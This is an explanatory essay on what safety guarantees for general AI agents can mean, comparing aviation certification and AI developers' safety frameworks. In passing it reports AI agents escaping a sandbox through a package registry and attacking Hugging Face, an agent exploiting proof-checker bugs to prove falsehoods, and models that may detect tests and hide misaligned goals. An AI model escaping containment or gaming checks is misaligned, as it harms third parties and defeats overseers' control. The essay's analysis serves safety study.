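# Safety Guarantees for AGI: Engineering Assurance, Formal Proof and Independent Audit

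## What a safety guarantee is

A safety guarantee is a claim that a stated harm will not occur, or will occur with at most a stated probability, under stated conditions. Makers of aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices must support such claims before regulators certify their products. The leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now publish safety frameworks, which are policies that tie what a model can do to tests, safeguards and decisions. These frameworks are meant to prevent catastrophic harm from increasingly general systems. How much a developer can credibly claim in a framework depends on the kind of guarantee it contains, and people use "guarantee" to mean at least four different things.

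*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which grew out of a conference of more than 100 researchers and officials, defines an AI agent as a system that makes plans, carries out multi-step tasks and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. A general agent pursues goals in this way across open-ended tasks, so nobody has listed in advance what it will do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a general agent that performs at about human level or above in most fields. A catastrophic failure is harm so large or irreversible that nobody can treat it as a lesson for the next version. A specification is a precise statement of which behaviours or outcomes are acceptable. A method is sound if everything it declares true is true, even if it leaves much undecided.

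### Four things with one name

A formal proof is a deduction, checkable by machine, that a mathematical description of a system has a stated property. Take a sandbox, an isolated environment in which a developer runs software it does not trust. "Nothing escapes" is a claim about every input and every length of run. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, write it as

Safe(P) = ∀x ∀s ¬Viol(P, x, s)

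or, in words: for every input x and every number of steps s, running the program P on x for s steps produces no violation. One input that leads to an escape refutes the claim. A thousand inputs that lead to none do not establish it, because it covers all the others too. A proof gets round the difficulty by reasoning from the program's code about any input whatever, without trying inputs one at a time.

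That guarantee is valuable, but it concerns a mathematical object. Kang and Kim list four conditions under which it carries over to the deployed system: the proof checker must be sound, the axioms must be consistent (inconsistent axioms prove everything), the formal definition of a violation must capture what people mean by an unsafe event, and the mathematical description must match the machine that is actually running. The proof establishes none of these. Even the proof checker can be unsound. The maintainers of Lean, a proof checker popular with mathematicians, fixed one soundness bug in version 4.32.1 and three more in version 4.34.0, and an agent built by OpenAI had turned one of these bugs into two distinct ways of proving a falsehood. An escape from the real sandbox would show that the guarantee was false, and investigators would have to find out which of the four conditions had failed.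 Where the system interacts with the physical world, the most likely failure is a mismatch between the description and the machine. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, likewise notes that the guarantees are only as good as the model.

A proven bound on a probability is a more modest claim that the chance of a violation is at most some number p. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple case. Suppose two redundant detectors each miss a hazard with probability at most 1/n, and their misses are independent. Then both miss it with probability at most 1/n². With n = 1,000, one in a thousand becomes one in a million. The multiplication is sound, but the misses may not be independent. If fog blinds both detectors at once, the chance that both miss could be as high as one in a thousand. The bound therefore depends on a deduction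 and on premises about rates and independence, which need evidence from the world. An accident rate far above p would refute the bound, as would the discovery that a premise was wrong. A single accident would not, because the bound allows for some accidents.

Other numbers are easily mistaken for proven bounds. Dalrymple and colleagues count as a quantitative guarantee an *estimate* of an upper bound that converges on the right value as computing power grows. Unlike a sound bound, this estimate may be too low at any given moment. Statistical testing produces a confidence interval, which is a range with a stated level of confidence in the method that produced it. According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a US National Science Foundation workshop, probabilistic guarantees are more feasible than worst-case ones for complex systems, but they are hard to combine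 when a larger system mixes AI with traditional software.

An engineering guarantee is a claim that a system is safe enough, based on design rules, tests, operating history, safety margins and whatever deduction is available. Bridges are the standard example. According to figures cited by Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. Engineers often present this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Failures in service can show that the claim is false if they occur more often than the engineers allowed for, or in a form they had not thought of.

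Another kind of promise is to follow a procedure, such as running certain tests before release or having a named officer sign the decision. This promise concerns an organisation's conduct and depends on records and the people who keep them. Skipping a step breaks it, but a disaster does not if everyone followed the procedure. Strictly speaking, then, a procedural promise alone is not a safety guarantee, because it excludes no harm. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, makes a related point about human sign-off in safety-critical work: recorded acceptance gives authority to a piece of work but does not establish that it is correct. Research that Tan reviews found that both experts and novices grew complacent about automated outputs, and that training alone did not prevent the resulting errors. Procedural promises still have an advantage, because an outsider with access to the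 records can check them without settling any hard question about the system.

### The parts of a guarantee

Any checkable safety guarantee has six parts: the harm it excludes, the boundary of the system, the operating conditions, the period it covers, the evidence for it, and the party who checks it.

The system boundary in a guarantee is easy to overlook. In July 2026, agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of an isolated test environment through its package registry, which supplies software components and was the only part of the environment with any internet access, though that access was restricted. About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Kang and Kim, citing OpenAI's report, write that the company had tested and validated the sandbox, but the agents chained together previously unknown vulnerabilities. The monitoring did not cover the path through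 the registry. A guarantee whose system boundary excluded the registry could have been true without protecting Hugging Face.

A guarantee also depends on operating conditions. Tan makes every guarantee conditional on a declared domain of valid inputs, and treats as a separate question whether earlier stages of the work deliver such inputs. Operating conditions can also change over time. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine an autonomous car that has driven a million miles without a test driver intervening. Human drivers then get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them, so the record no longer reflects the conditions the car faces.

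The period matters because risk accumulates over time. A risk of one in a million per hour is negligible over an afternoon but comes to nearly 1 per cent over a year of continuous running.

A favourable result is not enough evidence on its own. Tan applied his framework to the structural analysis of an aircraft wing spar, and some of the computed stresses were comfortably within limits. But the calculation divides the spar into a mesh of small elements, and there was too little evidence that a finer mesh would have given the same answer. Under criteria fixed beforehand, those results did not count as a pass, and the decision was left to an engineer.

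The claim "this model is safe" can't be checked unless it specifies which harms it covers, who will use the model, and how long the claim holds. If the model helps someone commit a crime, its developer can reply, perhaps honestly, that the claim didn't cover that sort of harm, that the user had removed a safeguard, or that the claim was about last year's version. Putting the claim in deductive form does little to help. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example of a deductive argument which concludes that a document-evaluation system is acceptable and safe because it passed all four of its safety layers (policy, testing, controls and monitoring). The conclusion follows only if passing those layers makes a system safe, which is what the argument needed to show.

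### One in a billion: the aviation rule

Civil aviation has answers to these questions. Under US rules for large transport aircraft, any "catastrophic failure condition" in the aircraft's systems must be "extremely improbable", meaning a probability on the order of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) or less per flight hour. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guidance circular for manufacturers from the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), supplies all six parts.

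| Part | The aviation rule |
|---|---|
| Harm excluded | Any single failure condition that would cause two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft |
| Boundary | Equipment and systems as installed, each alone and in relation to the others; other rules cover flight characteristics and the main structure |
| Operating conditions | The full normal envelope in the flight manual, plus the weather and other outside conditions that crews can reasonably expect; sabotage is outside the analysis |
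| Period | An average per flight hour over the operating life of all aircraft of the type |
| Evidence | Failure analysis, tests, service history and engineering judgement |
| Party who checks | The manufacturer shows compliance, and the FAA decides whether it agrees |

The figure itself has humble origins. In the 1960s, while certifying Concorde, the British aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. It guessed that 10 per cent of these came from the aircraft's systems, which gave a ceiling of one in ten million for all system failures together. Checking that total directly proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided by a hundred:

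10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

The limit of one in a billion per flight hour applies to a single failure condition, and a crash has many possible causes. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years would fly 90 million hours in all. In that time, a condition exactly at the limit would occur 0.09 times on average, and a hundred such conditions would together occur nine times on average. The FAA says explicitly that its figures are not targets for the accident rate. It keeps them because airlines' safety record under the whole method has been acceptable.

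Engineers justify a number like that with known physics, component data and a defined operating envelope, because test flying alone would take too many hours. They can use physics to work out how a valve or an actuator fails. The FAA will disregard a single failure only if experience and physics make it implausible that it would ever happen, or if the conditions that would make it fatal are extremely remote. Analysts feed measured failure rates for components into fault trees, diagrams that work backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could produce it. The FAA concedes that these data are rarely precise, and it accepts results up to three times the nominal limit. The operating envelope rules out many other possibilities, because the aircraft has to be safe only in conditions specified in writing.

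Accident investigations help regulators correct safety rules. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the final rule behind the current wording, addresses gaps exposed by accidents and incidents. Under the older regulations, the FAA could certify an aircraft with a hidden failure that could become catastrophic in combination with a second one. The new rule limits that risk. It also acts on recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US accidents. One was that manufacturers show an aircraft can keep flying and land after a flight control jams. The safety criteria being revised dated from 1970, so correcting them took decades and happened only after failures had exposed the gaps.

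The FAA still does not rely on the calculated probability alone. It does not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure is calculated to be, and a calculation of one in a billion carries little weight if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The FAA also considers it infeasible to put probabilities on crew errors. For complex systems, where exhaustive testing may be impossible, manufacturers use "development assurance", which is planned, systematic work to find and correct mistakes in requirements, design and implementation, with more rigour where a malfunction would have worse consequences. Much of this guarantee, one of the most respected in engineering, is therefore a promise to follow procedures, and it works because physics, data and a long service record support it.

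Little of this exists for a general agent. It has no equivalent of a flight manual for its tasks, and a neural network has no parts list with a failure rate for each part. Deliberate acts, which the aviation analysis leaves out, are a large part of the worry, whether by users or by the agent itself. A catastrophic failure, as defined here, would leave nobody able to learn from it. Harm is also hard to define. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a rule against a chatbot giving harmful advice would need a very detailed model of the world, because whether advice does harm depends on facts far outside the conversation. The question is which of the four is achievable for a general agent: a formal proof, a proven bound on the probability of catastrophe, an engineering guarantee, or only a promise to follow a procedure.

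## What developers' safety frameworks promise

The leading developers' frameworks contain loose engineering guarantees and promises to follow procedures, often mixed together. They offer no formal proof that a model is safe and no proven bound on the chance of catastrophe. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counted at least twelve companies with frameworks, more than double the number a year earlier.

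Most of these documents are based on an if-then rule. If a model becomes capable of something dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, the developer must have stronger safeguards in place before going further.

### What the developers claim

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, mentions guarantees mainly where Anthropic declines to give them. The policy has four thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned AI (AI with goals its developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings, and automated research. For three of the four, Anthropic writes that it cannot make guarantees. Its reasons are sensible: attackers adapt, and models "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". Anthropic does promise to keep or strengthen its existing protections against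 weapons misuse, to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and to publicly grade its progress on a list of goals called the Frontier Safety Roadmap. It also "expects" to meet some more demanding standards, but does not guarantee that it will.

OpenAI claims more, in two documents. OpenAI (2026) describes its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and the newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, as an account of how its practices fit emerging laws. The *Frontier Governance Framework* commits OpenAI to reducing severe risks to "acceptable levels" and to not deploying a model whose remaining risk is higher. This commitment is an engineering guarantee, since it amounts to a claim that a deployed model is safe enough. Severe harm includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to losses of over $1 billion, in a single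 incident.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is a convenient source on other developers. It compares twelve frameworks and quotes from them at length. The frameworks' wording varies a good deal in strength.

| Developer | Words that carry the claim | Kind of guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 3.4) | "we cannot make guarantees", with promises to maintain protections and report on risk | Mostly a promise to follow a procedure |
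| OpenAI | Risks mitigated to "acceptable levels" | Engineering guarantee |
| Google DeepMind | Thresholds where unmitigated models "may pose heightened risk of severe harm" | A definition of danger, to which procedures attach |
| Meta | "we will stop development" if a critical risk cannot be mitigated | Promise to follow a procedure |
| xAI | Thresholds, metrics and procedures that xAI "may utilize" | Hardly a promise at all |

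None of these claims gives a probability of catastrophe. OpenAI's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion specify the size of the harm but not its likelihood, whereas the aviation rule specifies both. OpenAI's phrase "acceptable levels" could mean one chance in a thousand per year or one in a million. Google DeepMind defines one of its biological thresholds by additional "expected harm", which is probability multiplied by size, but gives no figure for either. METR notes that xAI, unlike most developers, relies heavily on quantitative benchmarks. However, a benchmark score only measures performance on a test, and a further argument is needed to connect it to the risk of catastrophe.

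### From threshold to decision

OpenAI, for example, sets a qualitative threshold for biological and chemical risk: the model gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI cannot test this directly, so before release it runs proxy evaluations, which are scalable tests with a score set in advance to indicate that the model may have reached the threshold. A low score can help rule that out. Because a high score does not prove that the model has reached the threshold, OpenAI then gathers further evidence, for instance from experts who try to get dangerous help from the model, and makes "a holistic judgment". If it concludes that the model has crossed the threshold, it adds safeguards, judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and records its reasons.

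OpenAI treats a one-time test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and prompting may draw out more later. This is prudent, but a lower bound cannot by itself rule out greater capability. A low score is therefore reassuring only when combined with a safety margin, and OpenAI promises "appropriate" margins without giving their size. It does promise to record the foreseeable conditions under which its justification "may no longer hold". This is one of the more valuable commitments in the document, because it requires OpenAI to state in advance what would show that it was wrong.

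At Anthropic, internal experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment goes ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, afterwards. They need approval from both bodies only when a decision relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. The trust can also demand an outside review. Otherwise, outside review is required only if a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public report leaves out information that a reader would need to judge the risk.

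The companies can also change their frameworks. Anthropic's board approves amendments after consulting the trust, and Anthropic publishes them on or before the day they take effect. At OpenAI, the legal department oversees updates to the *Frontier Governance Framework* and presents important ones to two boards or board committees "for oversight". OpenAI publishes changes within 30 days of making them, so the public version may be out of date for up to a month.

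Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and some of the changes altered what the company had to achieve. In May 2025, the month it first put its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards into force, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 security standard had to protect against. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that a few employees able to steal a model hardly affected it. That may well be right, but the company still decided what the standard required at about the time it had to meet it.

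### The pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's central claim was much stronger. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". If the measures were not ready, Anthropic would have to stop.

A footnote allowed exceptions to the pledge, which many people had taken to be unconditional. Williams and Freund trace the footnote's history in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened the exception, saying that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of the policy's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections.

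Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change. First, thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, Anthropic pointed to a political climate that favoured competitiveness over regulation. Third, it doubted that one company could meet the higher standards alone, citing a report by the research organisation RAND that judged security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

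These reasons rest on a collective action argument that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund also report the argument that a company has an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed when doing so would bring enormous costs.

Anthropic replaced the pledge with narrower commitments to delay, which apply to "highly capable" models (those that cross the automated-research threshold) in two situations. If Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument,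 it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

Neither commitment covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, even though Anthropic worries most about this case and gives it as its reason for rewriting the policy. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in such a race, but it would not break the policy by continuing.

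Critics reply that if Anthropic meant its promise to depend on its rivals' behaviour, it could have said so in the main text. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic let people believe the commitment was binding. They also expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public pledge would have brought scrutiny, and a pause would have been a convincing sign of danger because it would have hurt the company. If Anthropic instead reports that the risk is too high but justifies deployment anyway, the report will not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments without adding the extra transparency.

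They nevertheless came to support the new version. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the pledge and paused, but it would have fallen behind. It could also have kept the pledge and used the escape clause, but it would have been tempted to understate how much risk it was adding. They preferred that it drop the pledge openly, because they had never thought a pause likely.

This is a reasonable defence of Anthropic's candour, but it does not restore the guarantee. Under the old text, deploying a model with unacceptable risk would have been a breach unless the footnote applied. Under the new text, Anthropic can report a high risk, explain why it thinks the benefits justify it, and still comply fully.

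### A threshold under revision

The delay commitments depend on the automated-research threshold. In early 2026, a model crossed this threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The company would then have had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that this was becoming harder to say with confidence and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Because of this uncertainty, it published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway.

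Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that test with a more demanding one, based on whether AI could compress two years of progress into one. It also dropped the requirement to write an affirmative case, although the new Risk Reports cover some of the same material.

Anthropic then had to explain what "two years in one" meant. In April it specified a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, which is different from a doubling in researchers' productivity. Anthropic gives an example. Suppose that in a normal year computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, which makes a ninefold gain in all. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one:

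9 × 9 = 81

In July the company added that the threshold would not be met if AI merely offset a slowdown from other causes. It said the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval includes the threshold of 2, so the measurement did not settle the matter. Staff who used the best internal model put their own productivity at about 12 times what it would have been without AI, so the choice between the two readings of "doubling" had mattered a great deal. Anthropic's own published estimate had been lower about six weeks earlier. The system card for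 Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document issued with that model, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, thezvi recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Five days after METR's report, Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic bases the decision on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", rather than on what it had observed from current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, Anthropic concluded that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that the filing and the system card can both be correct.

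The policy allows Anthropic to declare the threshold met if it either observes or expects a doubling. A declaration based on an expectation is very hard to contradict, because nobody can refute it by testing today's models, only by waiting to see whether progress slows. Allowing for expectations makes it possible to warn of a danger before it arrives, when a warning is more useful, but it also makes the declaration a judgement about the future that outsiders have little means to check.

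Meeting the threshold called for the measures in Anthropic's own plan, including comprehensive logs of its critical AI development work, research into far stronger security, systematic tests for misaligned behaviour, and outside review of the Risk Reports. It did not by itself require a pause.

### "Low", "very unlikely" and "cannot rule out"

When developers apply their frameworks to actual models, they state most conclusions in words rather than figures. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its case about misalignment into numbered claims. It rates expected harm from known misalignment as "low" and describes undetected severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere as "very unlikely". If such misalignment did exist, the report rates catastrophic harm from it as "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

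The claim of "very unlikely" rests on four lines of evidence, each of which supports only a weaker claim. Experience with earlier models and direct assessment of the models in question each make such misalignment "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately adversarial training and an examination of how Anthropic trained the models each make it "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support a stronger conclusion, but only if they don't all fail together. A model that recognises when it is being tested might pass the direct assessment while hiding its goals, and if earlier models did the same, experience with them would be weaker evidence too. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that such awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

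The discovery of one severely misaligned model would count heavily against the estimate "very unlikely", but how heavily depends on whether the phrase means one chance in twenty or one in ten thousand. "Low" expected harm is even harder to refute, because it is compatible with a frightening incident that happened to do little damage. If a later report changed the rating from "very low" to "low", outsiders could not tell whether the risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold.

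An informed outsider can still disagree with the reasoning. METR accepted in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then. METR had seen a private version of the report and much other internal data. Readers of the public version have less information. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that, when METR's wider findings appeared, a co-founder of Anthropic acknowledged that the company had redacted a lot, which made METR's work harder for others to check. He defended the redactions on the ground that the details could help competitors go faster.

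When a developer says it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability, it is describing its evidence and not claiming that the model is safe or dangerous. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because internal tests could not rule out that new models might help someone create biological weapons. OpenAI writes that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold on this basis, without direct evidence that they had. A further test that finds nothing alarming does not refute such a statement unless the evidence is strong enough to exclude the capability.

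Adding safeguards before danger is proven is safer than waiting for proof, and it worked in 2025 because the next level of safeguards was available at a tolerable cost. Anthropic says this about its own ASL-3 measures, but warns that higher levels may be different. If doubt about a model triggered protections that no company could supply, the developer would be under pressure to resolve the doubt in its own favour or rewrite the rule. Anthropic also found that its own uncertainty made a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

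### How outsiders compare the frameworks

In METR's December 2025 comparison, all twelve frameworks include safeguards on deployment, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates. Nine have capability thresholds, nine have conditions for halting deployment and eight have conditions for halting development. Only seven include an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing, without which a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks a capability.

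METR uses a checklist with supporting quotations, which shows whether a framework covers a topic but not how strong its commitments are. For example, METR counts xAI among the nine developers with thresholds, although xAI says it "may" use them. METR also credits Anthropic with conditions for halting both development and deployment, but it relies on version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, and the company has since rewritten those conditions.

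Williams and Freund assess a single framework in more depth and give no score. Their most serious remaining complaint about version 3.0 is that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. One of those goals was to build, by January 2027, an internal method for getting round its own weapons safeguards that would match the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for such weaknesses. The goal is precise, and comparing the two sets of findings could show that Anthropic had missed it. Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it made the comparison and met the goal on 6 October 2026, ahead of schedule, but it ran the test and judged the result itself.

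The clearest breaches on record are procedural, and Anthropic found them itself. In October 2024, after a year under its first policy, Anthropic listed several cases where it had not followed its rules to the letter. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and one set of evaluations, due every three months, had finished three days late. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It said the tight schedule had encouraged rushed testing, and it extended the interval to six months.

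## What a guarantee for a general agent would have to show

A framework that put a number on catastrophe would need a claim of this form:

∀u ∈ U, ∀a ∈ A: Pr(F during T | S, u, a) ≤ δ

The guarantee would have to show that the probability of at least one catastrophic failure F during the period T is no more than δ, however people use the system S within the permitted uses U and whichever of the stated adversaries A attack it. The number δ is a risk budget, the total probability of catastrophic failure that somebody has agreed to accept over that period.

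Each u stands for everything that all users do with the system during T. If the limit applied to each task separately, a developer could meet it on every one of a billion tasks and still make a catastrophe likely. The claim also has to hold for the worst u and the worst a, whereas the aviation rule averages over a fleet.

### Why generality makes the terms hard to fix

The permitted uses of a general agent have no natural boundary. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) call the methods for anticipating misuse immature, particularly for models whose abilities depend on the prompt, the tools they can reach and the systems around them. They add that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their models. A developer can shrink U on paper by forbidding every dangerous use in its terms of service. But the people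 it worries about will ignore those terms, so the developer still has to account for them in A.

The harm F needs a boundary too. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) borrow the legal test of whether the harm would have occurred but for the model. On its own this test is too broad, because a widely used model contributes a little to many harms. They suggest that a limit might cover only direct effects, which would include an attack by a malicious user but exclude the hardship of workers displaced by AI.

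The operating conditions are less settled than in aviation because markets, software and people react to AI agents, whereas weather does not react to aircraft. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the use of powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, and conclude that developers should assume conditions will drift away from those they tested.

Average failure rates are a poor guide to safety when adversaries are looking for failures. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that testers examined ChatGPT for several months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. If one prompt in a billion produces dangerous help, ordinary users will seldom find it by chance, but an attacker will search for it and can then publish it for others to copy.

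A developer can also run thousands of copies of a model at once. A thousand copies that each take one action a second complete a billion actions in under twelve days. A bound for one copy acting alone does not cover many copies running together. The copies share the same flaws, so one flaw can make them all fail (a common-cause failure). They can also cooperate, as about 700 agents did in the attack on Hugging Face.

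Finally, S changes. Developers update their models, and customers adapt them and build them into other products. Ziosi and colleagues find no standard way of listing what such a product depends on. A guarantee for one version does not cover the next unless the developer can show that the change makes no difference. Whether a system can verify that its own successor is safe is a further problem, with its own theorems. Developers often compare a new model only with its predecessor or with rival models, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can then rise unnoticed. If each release adds a risk of one in ten thousand per year, twenty releases add one in five hundred per year.

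### The arithmetic of many steps

Suppose a developer could fix all these terms. Small errors would still add up over a long run. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine a proof that an agent keeps to its specification for n steps, relative to a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the agent's actions affect its surroundings. Suppose that the world model is wrong with probability at most ε (epsilon) at each step. Then the agent keeps to the specification in the real world with probability at least

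(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a million and the agent takes a million steps, this comes to about 0.37. The developer can guarantee only a 37 per cent chance of getting through without a violation. When the total risk is small, it is roughly n × ε, so keeping it to one in a thousand over a billion steps requires

ε ≈ 0.001 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 10⁻¹²

or one in a trillion per step. The table gives the highest risk of a violation that the formula allows.

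| Chance of error per step | 1,000 steps | 1 million steps | 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 63% | Almost 100% |
| One in a billion | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 63% |
| One in a trillion | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |

How strict a limit of one in a trillion per step is depends on the length of a step, which is arbitrary. Halving each step doubles n and should halve ε. At one step per second, the limit is 3.6 in a billion per hour, slightly looser than the aviation limit for a single failure condition. Engineers have met limits of that order, but they used physics and component data that developers of general agents lack.

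The formula assumes that the chance of error at each step is at most ε, regardless of what happened in earlier steps. If the developer knows only that each step taken by itself has an error rate of at most ε, errors at different steps could be related in any way, and the guaranteed lower bound on the chance of completing all n steps without error is 1 − nε. The difference between the two bounds is negligible for a billion steps with an error rate of one in a trillion, but for a million steps at one in a million the second bound is zero, so the developer can guarantee nothing.

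The formula is sometimes much too pessimistic. It treats every error in the world model as a possible violation, although most errors would be harmless. Errors may also be correlated. If the world model's only possible error is one deep flaw that would make it wrong at every step, a million steps are no riskier than one.

The formula can also give false comfort. It needs a ceiling on ε that holds for all n steps, and a developer may have only an average from early, uneventful use. Attackers look for the situations in which the world model is wrong. The argument for the ceiling may itself be mistaken, too. Suppose a proof leaves a total risk of one in a thousand, but there is one chance in a hundred that it rests on a basic error. Without knowing what would happen in that case, the developer can't support a bound better than about 1.1 per cent:

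0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.011

Making the per-step figure even smaller would barely improve this. The developer would do better to look for the basic error.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an agent for a limited time, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again. A shorter period makes each claim easier to prove, but it does not increase the total risk that is acceptable. Twelve monthly approvals that each allow a risk of one in a thousand together allow a risk of about 1.2 per cent over the year.

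### How small should δ be?

Regulators in other industries often set several limits instead of one. A societal risk curve sets a maximum yearly frequency for accidents of each size, so an accident that kills a thousand people must be much rarer than one that kills ten. Dalrymple and colleagues want limits of this kind for AI, ideally chosen by collective deliberation.

Existing limits on acceptable risk vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from one in a million per year, in a British rule on transporting dangerous substances, to one in 100 billion per year, in a Swiss rule on fixed installations and tunnels. A regulator that copied a limit from another industry could therefore choose between limits that differ by a factor of 100,000.

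Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, has proposed a limit on the risk of human extinction. In an interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he takes one in ten million per year as the acceptable risk of a nuclear meltdown and argues that the acceptable risk of extinction must therefore be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes testimony in which he favours a figure closer to one in 100 million per year.

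Russell's limit of a one in 100 million chance of extinction per year is less extreme than it sounds. It is only ten to a hundred times stricter than the limit for a meltdown. With eight billion people alive, it amounts to 80 expected deaths a year, not counting future generations. The Swiss limit for an accident that kills a thousand people is even stricter, although it applies to individual installations and Russell's applies to AI as a whole.

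AI researchers' own estimates of the risk are far above this limit. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports estimates of 10 per cent, 20 per cent and sometimes far more for an AI catastrophe. Russell concludes that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow", which implies a present risk of about one in a thousand per year. A risk of 10 per cent in a single year would be ten million times his limit, but the estimates usually don't specify a period. Spread over a century, 10 per cent is roughly one in a thousand per year.

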